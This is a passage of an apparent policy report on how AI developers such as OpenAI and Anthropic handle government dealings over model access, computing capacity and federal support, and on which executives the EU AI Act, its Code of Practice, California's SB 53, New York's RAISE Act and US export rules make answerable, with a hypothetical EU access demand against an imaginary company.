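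Mythos 5 began to return on June 26, the day OpenAI opened its preview, but responsibility was easier to trace under the compulsory measure for Mythos 5 than under the voluntary one for the preview. Lutnick signed a letter with a list of permitted organizations attached, so an organization left off the list knew which official had excluded it and which legal power he claimed. A company had already sued over the original order.

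Customers also had no guarantee of fairness when companies alone decided who got early access. Anthropic could leave a company out of Glasswing for any lawful reason, or without giving a reason, but that company could then try OpenAI. If a government official objects to Ferrin, the objection may apply at every American developer in the program, and Ferrin may never hear of it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics.

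The arrangement also gives each side an excuse. OpenAI could save its few early-access places for its largest customers and tell everyone else that the government is still reviewing them. An official could keep out a company for political reasons and leave OpenAI to tell the company it was refused.

Altman can answer for accepting the limited preview, but he probably didn't study each name. If criminals later break into a water utility through a flaw that Sol would have found, OpenAI's directors may ask why Ferrin had to wait. To answer them, OpenAI would need a record of who proposed Ferrin, when it sent the name to the government, which office replied and what OpenAI did next. An accountable executive who kept that record could tell Ferrin whether OpenAI had proposed it, even if the government's reply had to stay secret. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly given anyone that job.

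## OpenAI's dealings with governments over computing capacity

In July 2026, weeks after the White House reviewed the first customers for GPT-5.6, OpenAI was negotiating to lease an Ohio data center site whose electricity the US government controls. Several executives could claim responsibility for such a deal, because the finance chief has to fund it, the people who run the chips know how much power they need, and the policy team knows the officials. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, three OpenAI executives spoke or wrote about federal help for such projects, but they did not all describe the same kind of help.

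### Lehane's letter to the White House

OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, but expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Almost any federal help with construction or borrowing costs would therefore be valuable to it.

On October 27, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) proposed extending the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI servers, AI data centers and parts for the electricity grid. Congress had created this tax credit for chip factories, and it covers 35% of a company's eligible investment. The owner of a data center with $1 billion in eligible costs would receive a credit of $350 million.

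Lehane separately proposed grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as copper, electrical steel and transformers. He also wanted faster permits and a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the country had added in 2024.

OpenAI had approved the letter for publication, but it got little attention until November 7, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported the request. By then, OpenAI's finance chief had made federal support a political problem.

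### Friar's "backstop"

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips. Asked if she meant a subsidy, she said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025).

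With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Friar mentioned two advantages of this: the lender charges less interest and will lend more against the same chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said, "Exactly." Asked whether she had been talking to the White House about making this formal, Friar neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that the White House was always bringing OpenAI in for its expert view, the conservative news site The Blaze reported.

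Friar withdrew the remark that night on LinkedIn. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on government and business building industrial capacity together, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Her post changed the position as well as the wording, because she had also said "guarantee" and explained what it would do for borrowers.

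### The replies from Sacks and Altman

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, answered on Thursday that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025) quotes him as writing that the country had at least five major companies building the most advanced models and that others would replace any that failed. A bailout rescues a company already in trouble, and neither Friar nor Lehane had asked for one. Sacks's answer therefore did not rule out the tax credit or guarantees to chip factories.

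Sam Altman wrote in a clarification later that day, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reported his one exception, that OpenAI had talked to the government about loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, though it had not formally applied. He also suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity themselves, provided the public benefited, according to the technology site CIOL.

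Altman returned to the subject on Friday to support the tax credit in Lehane's letter. He called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to a Reuters report carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH. A tax credit costs the government a predictable share of each project, while a guarantee costs it nothing unless the borrower defaults, in which case it may owe most of the loan. But with the credit, the government would still be spending public money on data centers, even if OpenAI prospered.

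### Whether the three positions were consistent

OpenAI had also published a policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), in September. The table compares it with the three executives' statements.

| Date in 2025 | Source | Federal help | Who would receive it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Policy paper | Loan guarantees | AI companies buying US-made chips | For |
| October 27 | Lehane | Tax credit | Investors in AI servers, data centers and grid parts | For |
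| October 27 | Lehane | Grants, loans, loan guarantees | Manufacturers | For |
| November 5 | Friar | Loan guarantees | Companies financing chips, such as OpenAI | For, then withdrawn |
| November 6 | Altman | Loan guarantees | OpenAI's data centers | Against |
| November 6 | Altman | Loan guarantees | US chip factories | Discussed with government |
| November 7 | Altman | Tax credit | As in Lehane's letter | For |

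Altman and Lehane were consistent with each other. Friar contradicted both, because her guarantee would have helped the companies that buy chips. But her position was close to the one OpenAI had published two months earlier, and left out only the condition that the chips be American. In that September paper, OpenAI supported more loan guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips", partly to reduce those companies' financing costs.

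The September paper is harder to reconcile with Altman's denial. Chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data center, so a guarantee on the chips covers much of that cost. Altman could answer that the September proposal was meant to give American chip factories reliable customers and that OpenAI never requested a guarantee for a particular site. Both points may be true, but a bank that lent OpenAI money for chips would have the same protection whatever the program's purpose.

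Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also found the company's statements inconsistent, but she partly misread them. In a letter to Altman dated January 28, 2026, Warren (2026) wrote that Friar had "echoed" Lehane's October requests, and she referred to OpenAI's request to the science office for a "federal backstop". Lehane had not requested a backstop for OpenAI, and the loan guarantees he requested were for manufacturers. She had better evidence in a letter OpenAI sent the same office in March 2025. That letter proposed tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure.

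Warren also asked Altman for the dates and participants of every conversation OpenAI had with the government about loan guarantees for data centers. Altman's posts had disclosed talks about chip factories, but not who conducted them. It could have been Friar, Lehane, someone from the department that buys the chips, or Altman himself.

Each executive was probably describing the part of the problem they knew. Friar knew what would make lenders comfortable, and Lehane knew what a Republican White House might accept. Altman needed two days of public posts to explain which of these was company policy. If an executive had been accountable for the company's position on federal support, that person could have compared the September paper with the October letter before Friar went on stage.

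### From guarantees to a government stake

By the summer of 2026, discussion in Washington had turned to whether the government should own shares in leading AI companies. In early June, President Trump hinted that he liked the idea, while Sacks, who had left office, warned against it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A month later, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that political pressure on the company was rising and that Altman saw a public stake as the best way to share the gains from AI.

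A 5% stake would have been worth $25 billion at OpenAI's valuation in November 2025. Unlike a loan guarantee, it would move money from OpenAI to the government. But the government would lose money if OpenAI failed, which would give officials a reason to rescue it. The government would also profit from OpenAI's sales while deciding how strictly to regulate it. This fits poorly with Altman's statement in November that governments should not pick winners or losers.

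OpenAI meanwhile looked for a backstop in the private sector. On July 26, Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the Ohio site, which a subsidiary of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank is developing. The site would have 10 GW of capacity and could cost more than $500 billion, including the chips. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia's guarantee would let the developer borrow on better terms. Friar had described this kind of help coming from the government. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported that critics called the structure circular because Nvidia would be supporting a customer that buys its chips.

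The government was still involved, because it controls the site's electricity, which Japan is paying for under a trade deal. People familiar with the matter told Gardizy and her colleagues that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power. One of these people said that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to Lutnick about the site.

In November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would press ahead with its data centers and keep building relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need". Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) also reported that the company would stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing sites. Such an agreement might have prevented a county official from telling residents what OpenAI was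 proposing.

The same week, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The promise apparently wouldn't apply to the Ohio site, which OpenAI would only lease. But the company also proposed industry rules to protect residents regardless of who builds a campus.

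### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI also negotiates over computing capacity with foreign governments through OpenAI for Countries, a program it launched on May 7, 2025, with a first goal of 10 projects (OpenAI, 2025). The program offers governments help building data centers in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and needs, security measures for the models, and a shared fund for startups. In return, the partner country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's program for building data centers, including those in the United States. OpenAI does this "in coordination with the US government", so a foreign ministry negotiating with OpenAI is also partly negotiating with Washington.

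OpenAI for Countries does not belong clearly to one department. OpenAI described it as part of Stargate, an infrastructure project, but published the announcement under Global Affairs. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was the first executive to present it abroad, though he came from neither the infrastructure nor the global affairs side. He toured Asia in May and June 2025 to meet governments and possible private partners. By September 2026 the head of the program was George Osborne, a former British chancellor (finance minister).

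The first agreement was with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected to open in 2026. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE will also invest in Stargate sites in the United States and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI thanked Trump for making the agreement possible.

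The announcement doesn't state the cost of the cluster, the size of the UAE's investment, how the partners would divide the cost, or who signed for either side. The $1.4 trillion it mentions is a separate Emirati commitment to invest in the American economy as a whole. OpenAI's American plans allow a rough estimate of the cluster's cost. Lehane put Stargate at $500 billion for 10 GW, and the Ohio site would cost about the same for the same capacity. At that rate, 1 GW would cost about $50 billion, though the cost in Abu Dhabi may differ.

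Few governments can afford a project of that size, a problem that *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) raised within weeks of the launch. A project can also stall after it is announced, as one did in Britain. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OpenAI was one of several companies that announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside a technology deal between the British and American governments in September 2025. OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April 2026. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) also describes an earlier investigation, which found that the planned location for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard.

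An infrastructure team would normally inspect a site before its company promised to build there. The political timetable probably took priority here, because the two governments had a deal to celebrate. Osborne has since turned to Canada, which he thinks has the energy and land that data centers need (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

OpenAI's agreement with Chile is much more modest. On November 17, 2026, Altman and Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum on training civil servants and helping startups (CNN Chile, *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo para capacitar a funcionarios*). The memorandum is non-binding and sets no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*), so Altman's signature committed OpenAI to very little. A US Commerce Department export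 program supports the agreement, and OpenAI is one of the program's anchor partners. Lutnick, whose department is therefore helping OpenAI sell abroad, also helps decide who gets the power in Ohio.

### One executive for compute and government talks

OpenAI divides responsibility for computing capacity and talks with the Commerce Department among Friar, Lehane, Osborne and its Compute department, and Altman settles their disagreements. At Anthropic, chief compute officer Tom Brown has handled both.

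One advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that the negotiator knows the facts. An executive responsible for both subjects would have known in November 2025 what lenders wanted and what OpenAI had already requested from the White House. They would also have had good reason to look at the British site, because they would later have to build on it.

A compute executive can also keep the promises that matter to a utility or a governor. OpenAI has offered to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and in the September paper it described systems that can take a training run offline at short notice. Lehane repeated the offer in his letter, but a policy chief doesn't normally decide when to interrupt a training run. The head of compute can tell the utility how many megawatts the company will give up, how quickly and how often, and then order the engineers to do it.

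The main risk is that the company's need for electricity will affect what it tells the government about regulation. An executive might meet Lutnick on Monday about electricity for Ohio and on Wednesday about a request to delay a new model. Even if Lutnick doesn't connect the two, the delay may seem a small concession to an executive whose main task is to get the electricity, since an argument could put that at risk. The same executive might advise against supporting a state safety law that the administration dislikes, even if the company's safety researchers think it is a good law.

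Both companies face this pressure. According to a single source, Anthropic was discussing the Ohio site with Lutnick within weeks of his decision to lift the export controls on its models. OpenAI was in advanced talks about the site around the time it accepted limits on GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that either company traded a concession on its models for electricity. OpenAI complained publicly about the limits, which a company anxious to please Lutnick might have avoided.

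Dividing the two jobs doesn't remove the pressure, since every chief executive has both problems and Lutnick knows what each company needs. It helps only if the executive responsible for regulation can object without the compute chief's consent. A company could still send its compute chief to negotiate over electricity while giving someone else authority over testing and release dates. If an official then hinted that the electricity depended on a concession about a model, the compute chief could truthfully say that a colleague made that decision.

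## Laws and company policies that name a responsible person

A company can largely choose whether its compute chief, policy chief or chief executive talks to a government. But a few rules require it to identify someone to receive an official's letter, sign the reply or manage the risk the letter is about. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind for AI models. Much older American rules on weapons exports and classified work describe the responsible individual most precisely.

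### Who answers for a company under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, wherever their developer is based. Its obligations for "providers", the companies that put such models on the European market, took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to demand information or access a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By early December 2026, it had held these powers for four months.

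Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative inside it, by written mandate, before selling a model there. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release, and cooperates with the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. Officials may write to the representative instead of the provider. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces the full article on its website about the act.

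The representative must also resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. Article 54 doesn't stop a company from appointing its own European subsidiary, whose managers would then have to report their parent company to its regulator. An outside firm could report the company more easily, but it would know less about what happens inside it.

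Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The provider or its representative must answer. For a company, this means "the persons authorised to represent them by law or by their statutes", usually directors or officers who can sign for the company under corporate law and its bylaws. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client stays fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

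*Article 92* lets the European Commission demand access to the model itself if documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The same authorized persons must provide the access. Article 92 doesn't repeat the sentence that lets lawyers act for a client, which makes sense because an outside lawyer can't give officials access to a company's servers.

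*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows fines on the provider of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations, including giving wrong answers and failing to give access. These articles set no fine for the executive who signed.

The act requires someone with legal authority to act for the company, but lets the company decide who that is. Anthropic's board could authorize its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, or a little-known lawyer, and either would satisfy Articles 91 and 92.

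### The four responsibilities in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice specifies how a company should divide the work of managing systemic risk, which the AI Act itself doesn't do. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the act in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

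Signatories promise in Commitment 8 to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The commitment distinguishes four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What the work is | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
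| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including through risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
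| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The last column is optional. A company that follows it, in a way that suits its risks, is presumed to have defined responsibilities clearly enough. A company that uses a different arrangement would have to justify it to the AI Office.

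The most useful distinction is between owning a risk and monitoring it. The head of research owns the risk because that person can change the model, delay it or assign more people to its safeguards. But the same person also wants to release the model, so the code assigns monitoring to an executive who has no product to launch. A compute chief like Anthropic's Tom Brown would be an awkward choice of monitor, because someone in that job supplies computing power to research and product development, which are the code's examples of risky core activities.

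The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) assigns roles to a company's "management body", a term that fits European companies better than American ones. The code's glossary gives this body an executive function, which is to set strategy and run the company day to day, and a supervisory function, which is to monitor the people who do so. In an American company, the officers mostly handle the executive function and the board handles the supervisory one, subject to directors' separate duties under corporate law.

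The chapter also requires each signatory to write a safety framework. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must describe whether, and by what process, input from governments influences decisions to develop, release or use a model. The White House gave this kind of input in 2026 when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. On a plain reading, OpenAI's framework should describe how such a request leads to a decision.

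However, a company could satisfy the measure by describing a process without naming the executive who can agree to the request. Customers might not learn much from the framework either, because the company gives it to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### An AI Office demand for access to a model

Larkfield, the imaginary company whose departments gave a cybersecurity agency three different answers, now sells its model in Europe. It is based in California, has an authorized representative in Dublin and took in €4 billion last year. The scientific panel that advises the European Commission issues an alert that the model may be able to plan attacks on power grids.

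The AI Office first invites Larkfield to a "structured dialogue", an optional conversation about its tests and safeguards. Article 92 doesn't restrict who may speak for a company at this stage, so Larkfield sends its head of policy. The officials are not satisfied, and after the AI Office consults the board of national representatives, the Commission adopts a formal decision demanding access.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the procedure. The decision must set a deadline and specify the technical means of access. The European Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights, and every level of access that Larkfield's employees have. It may also make Larkfield turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

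The decision goes to the representative in Dublin on a Thursday, and the deadline is counted from Friday. Larkfield's general counsel in California should read the forwarded message that day. Larkfield can ask for more time, but only if it gives reasons and asks before the deadline passes.

The bylaws authorize the chief executive to act for Larkfield, so the chief executive has the legal duty to provide access, but other people do the work. The safety team prepares a version of the model without its usual refusals, and the security team creates accounts for the evaluators. The head of compute sets aside chips because the Commission can require a minimum speed. Larkfield may also object in writing to an outside expert, such as one who recently did contract work for a competitor. The head of policy has handled every conversation with officials in Brussels so far but can't deliver any of this.

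The Commission has meanwhile sent questions under Article 91 about the safeguards. Larkfield's outside lawyers write and submit the answers. Documents sent to the Commission digitally need a qualified electronic signature, which in EU law is equivalent to a handwritten one and belongs to an identified person. The reply therefore has a named person's signature, but the regulation doesn't specify which officer or lawyer must sign.

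The reply wrongly states that the evaluators have the same access as Larkfield's own testers. An engineer forgot to remove a filter that blocks questions about power grids. For two weeks the evaluators are reassured by the model's apparent lack of knowledge about the subject, until one of them notices that its refusals all use similar wording.

Larkfield has supplied incorrect information. It has arguably also failed to provide access, since the regulation prohibits technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. If the Commission finds negligence, the maximum fine is 3% of €4 billion, or €120 million. The Commission must first send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. This time the company must attach written proof that whoever submits the reply has authority to act for it. Larkfield can challenge a fine before the EU's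 Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Neither the engineer nor the person who signed owes any part of the fine, and Larkfield can't avoid the fine by blaming its lawyers. The chief executive will want to know who was supposed to compare the reply with the model, which the act doesn't specify. Under the code, the head of research would be responsible for the problem, and the chief risk officer should have caught it.

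Restrictions on the model may matter more than the fine. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request new safeguards. The Commission may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act.

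An American company could also face conflicting demands from the US government and the European Commission. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. If similar controls applied to Larkfield's model, the company would need a US license before it could obey the Commission. The executive who signs for the company in Brussels and the one who talks to Washington would each need to know what the other had promised.

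### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own procedures.

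California's 2025 law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, doesn't require the company to name a responsible officer. The report that accompanies each new model must include a way for the public to contact the developer, which could be a web form. The law mentions senior people mainly as those who must be told about problems. The company must give risk staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and it must share those concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing.

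New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows much of the wording of California's law, including the passage on internal governance, but also adds a filing with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

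Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, so it would probably have to file again if its main contact left.

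This contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries" about the act from the new office or any other government body. The contact needs no power to answer inquiries or agree to anything, so a company could give the job to a junior lawyer who forwards every message. The rule would still have helped the cybersecurity agency that wrote to three parts of Larkfield, if its question had been about the act.

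Someone also has to know how each set of rules defines an emergency. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. A signatory of the EU code must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. In California and New York, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If it does, the company has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger.

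The California and New York laws penalize the company, not its officers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A federal law could override SB 53, but Congress had not passed a national standard by September 2026.

### Weapons exports, classified work and ordinary exports

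The US rules on arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, require more of an individual than any of the AI laws do. A company needs a State Department license to export military equipment or technical data, and an "empowered official" must sign the application. The official must be an American employee who has authority over policy or management, is authorized in writing by the company to sign, and understands export law and the penalties for breaking it.

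An empowered official has independent authority to look into any aspect of a proposed export, check that it is legal and refuse to sign. The regulations protect a refusal from "prejudice or other adverse recourse", so the company may not punish the official for it. A sales director with a large contract at stake can't simply order the official to sign. Larkfield's head of safety needed this protection before it was fair to blame that person for a leak.

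The arms rules cover items on the US Munitions List, which could include a model specially designed for a weapon but would not normally include general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

Companies that handle classified information need a facility clearance, a government decision that they can be trusted with it. The rules for cleared contractors require a "senior management official" with ultimate authority over the facility's operations. This official appoints the security officer in writing and must stay fully informed about the classified work. The official can delegate tasks but not accountability for managing the facility. This role is almost exactly that of an accountable executive, but only for protecting secrets. The rules don't make the official responsible for what the Pentagon does with a model, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute.

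Neither post has an equivalent in the Export Administration Regulations, the ordinary export rules that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These rules put duties on the exporter and the license applicant, and a company can choose which employee submits its applications. The department advises companies to have senior managers support a compliance program and to give the program's staff enough authority, but following this advice is voluntary.

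Anyone who willfully violates the export-control statute can face up to 20 years in prison, whatever their title. But that liability depends on what the person knew and did, so the department can't use it to determine in advance whom to call.

No regulation made Amodei or Brown the responsible official for exports, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could address his first letter to Amodei and a later one to Brown. If the arms rules had applied, someone with a protected right to refuse would have had to sign any license application. Brown may have had that much independence in practice because he is a co-founder, but a compliance manager in his place would not have.

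### Safety officers in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies on dangerous capabilities before the law required them. The policies differ in how far they make one person responsible.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the officer was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the company designed and carried out the policy well. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The officer also received reports of violations and had to tell the board promptly about those that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these duties may no longer apply.

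In that version, the officer's duties included reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. An agreement to give an agency a model without its normal safeguards would presumably have counted as a major contract. But the review covered only catastrophic risk, so the officer would have had no special say over Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, which came from its usage policy.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Someone of his rank can stop a release more easily than a compliance manager can. But a chief science officer who helps run research would be a poor fit for the monitoring role in the EU code, which has to go to someone without that responsibility. Anthropic could treat Kaplan as an owner of the risk and give the monitoring role to another executive.

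Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff first reviews the evidence on the model and recommends safeguards, and the board can reverse the decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also handled OpenAI's dealings with the White House over GPT-5.6, so unless he had designated someone else to make the release decision, he was both negotiating the release and judging whether the model was safe.

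Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sends plans for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal councils on safety and responsibility. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than one officer has, but an official with an urgent question has no single person to call, and no individual member has to answer for the council's decision.

The companies also made different promises about telling governments.

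| Company and policy | Who decides | Promise to notify a government |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Will tell a relevant US agency if a model needs stronger protection than the policy's second level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | No general promise |
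| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Internal councils | Aims to share information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and sharing would help make AI safe |

Anthropic made the firmest promise, and it applied in May 2025, when the company put its Claude Opus 4 model under the third level of protection. The policy did not say who should contact the agency, so the Responsible Scaling Officer, the policy team or the researchers who tested the model could have done it.

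### The power to make promises

Most of these rules concern risk and compliance. They determine who checks a model, receives a letter or signs a form, but seldom who may offer a government something in return for its approval. Even the empowered official mainly has the right to refuse.

Suppose that during Larkfield's dialogue with the AI Office, its head of policy offers to block all questions about power grids for European customers, hoping to avoid a recall. Under Article 93, the Commission can accept the offer, make it binding and close the matter. Articles 91 and 92 specify who must act for a company, but Article 93 doesn't specify who can make an offer. Larkfield might then discover that its engineers can't build the promised filter. It could argue that the offer was unauthorized, but officials would have had good reason to think that a senior executive at a formal meeting could speak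 for the company.

SB 53, California's AI safety law, has a similar gap. It doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. In principle, a sales executive negotiating with the Pentagon could agree to terms that displace part of the law, and SB 53 doesn't require the company's safety staff to approve or even see those terms. The exception is narrow because the conflict must be strict, but the people most likely to create one work in government sales.

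The rules of the US program for trusted partners are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they require a company to name someone who may agree to its list of early users.

Companies could fill these gaps themselves, and SB 53 would help enforce the result, because a large developer that violates its own published framework is breaking the law. If Larkfield's framework required the head of safety to approve any promise to a government about safeguards, and its chief executive skipped that step, the company could be fined up to $1 million. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the head of safety could cite a legal obligation when asking to see the draft.

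## Board and trust oversight of government dealings

A head of safety can ask to see a draft promise to a government, but only the board of directors can overrule a promise the chief executive has made. Anthropic had to explain its unusual board to investors when it sold shares to the public in 2026. The company published its prospectus on October 26, and on November 20 it announced that the sale had closed at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

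### Anthropic's legal purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

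This status would have protected directors whether they backed Dario Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February or accepted the terms. They could have justified the lost revenue by arguing that mass surveillance harms the public, or justified a deal by arguing that national defense benefits humanity. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, thought the structure left the company wide leeway to judge its own benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The Pentagon dispute was such a test, but Anthropic had no public shareholders then.

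Shareholders can now sue if they think the board has balanced competing interests badly. Delaware law requires them to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on an exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the November 20 closing price, $2 million was about 22,500 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could easily own. Winning would be much harder, because a court will generally accept any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have made.

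### The trust, the founders and the employees

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them through a special share, Class T, and can remove the directors it elects. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a single Class F share carries 50.1% of their vote however many shares the company sells, so its owner decides all three elections.

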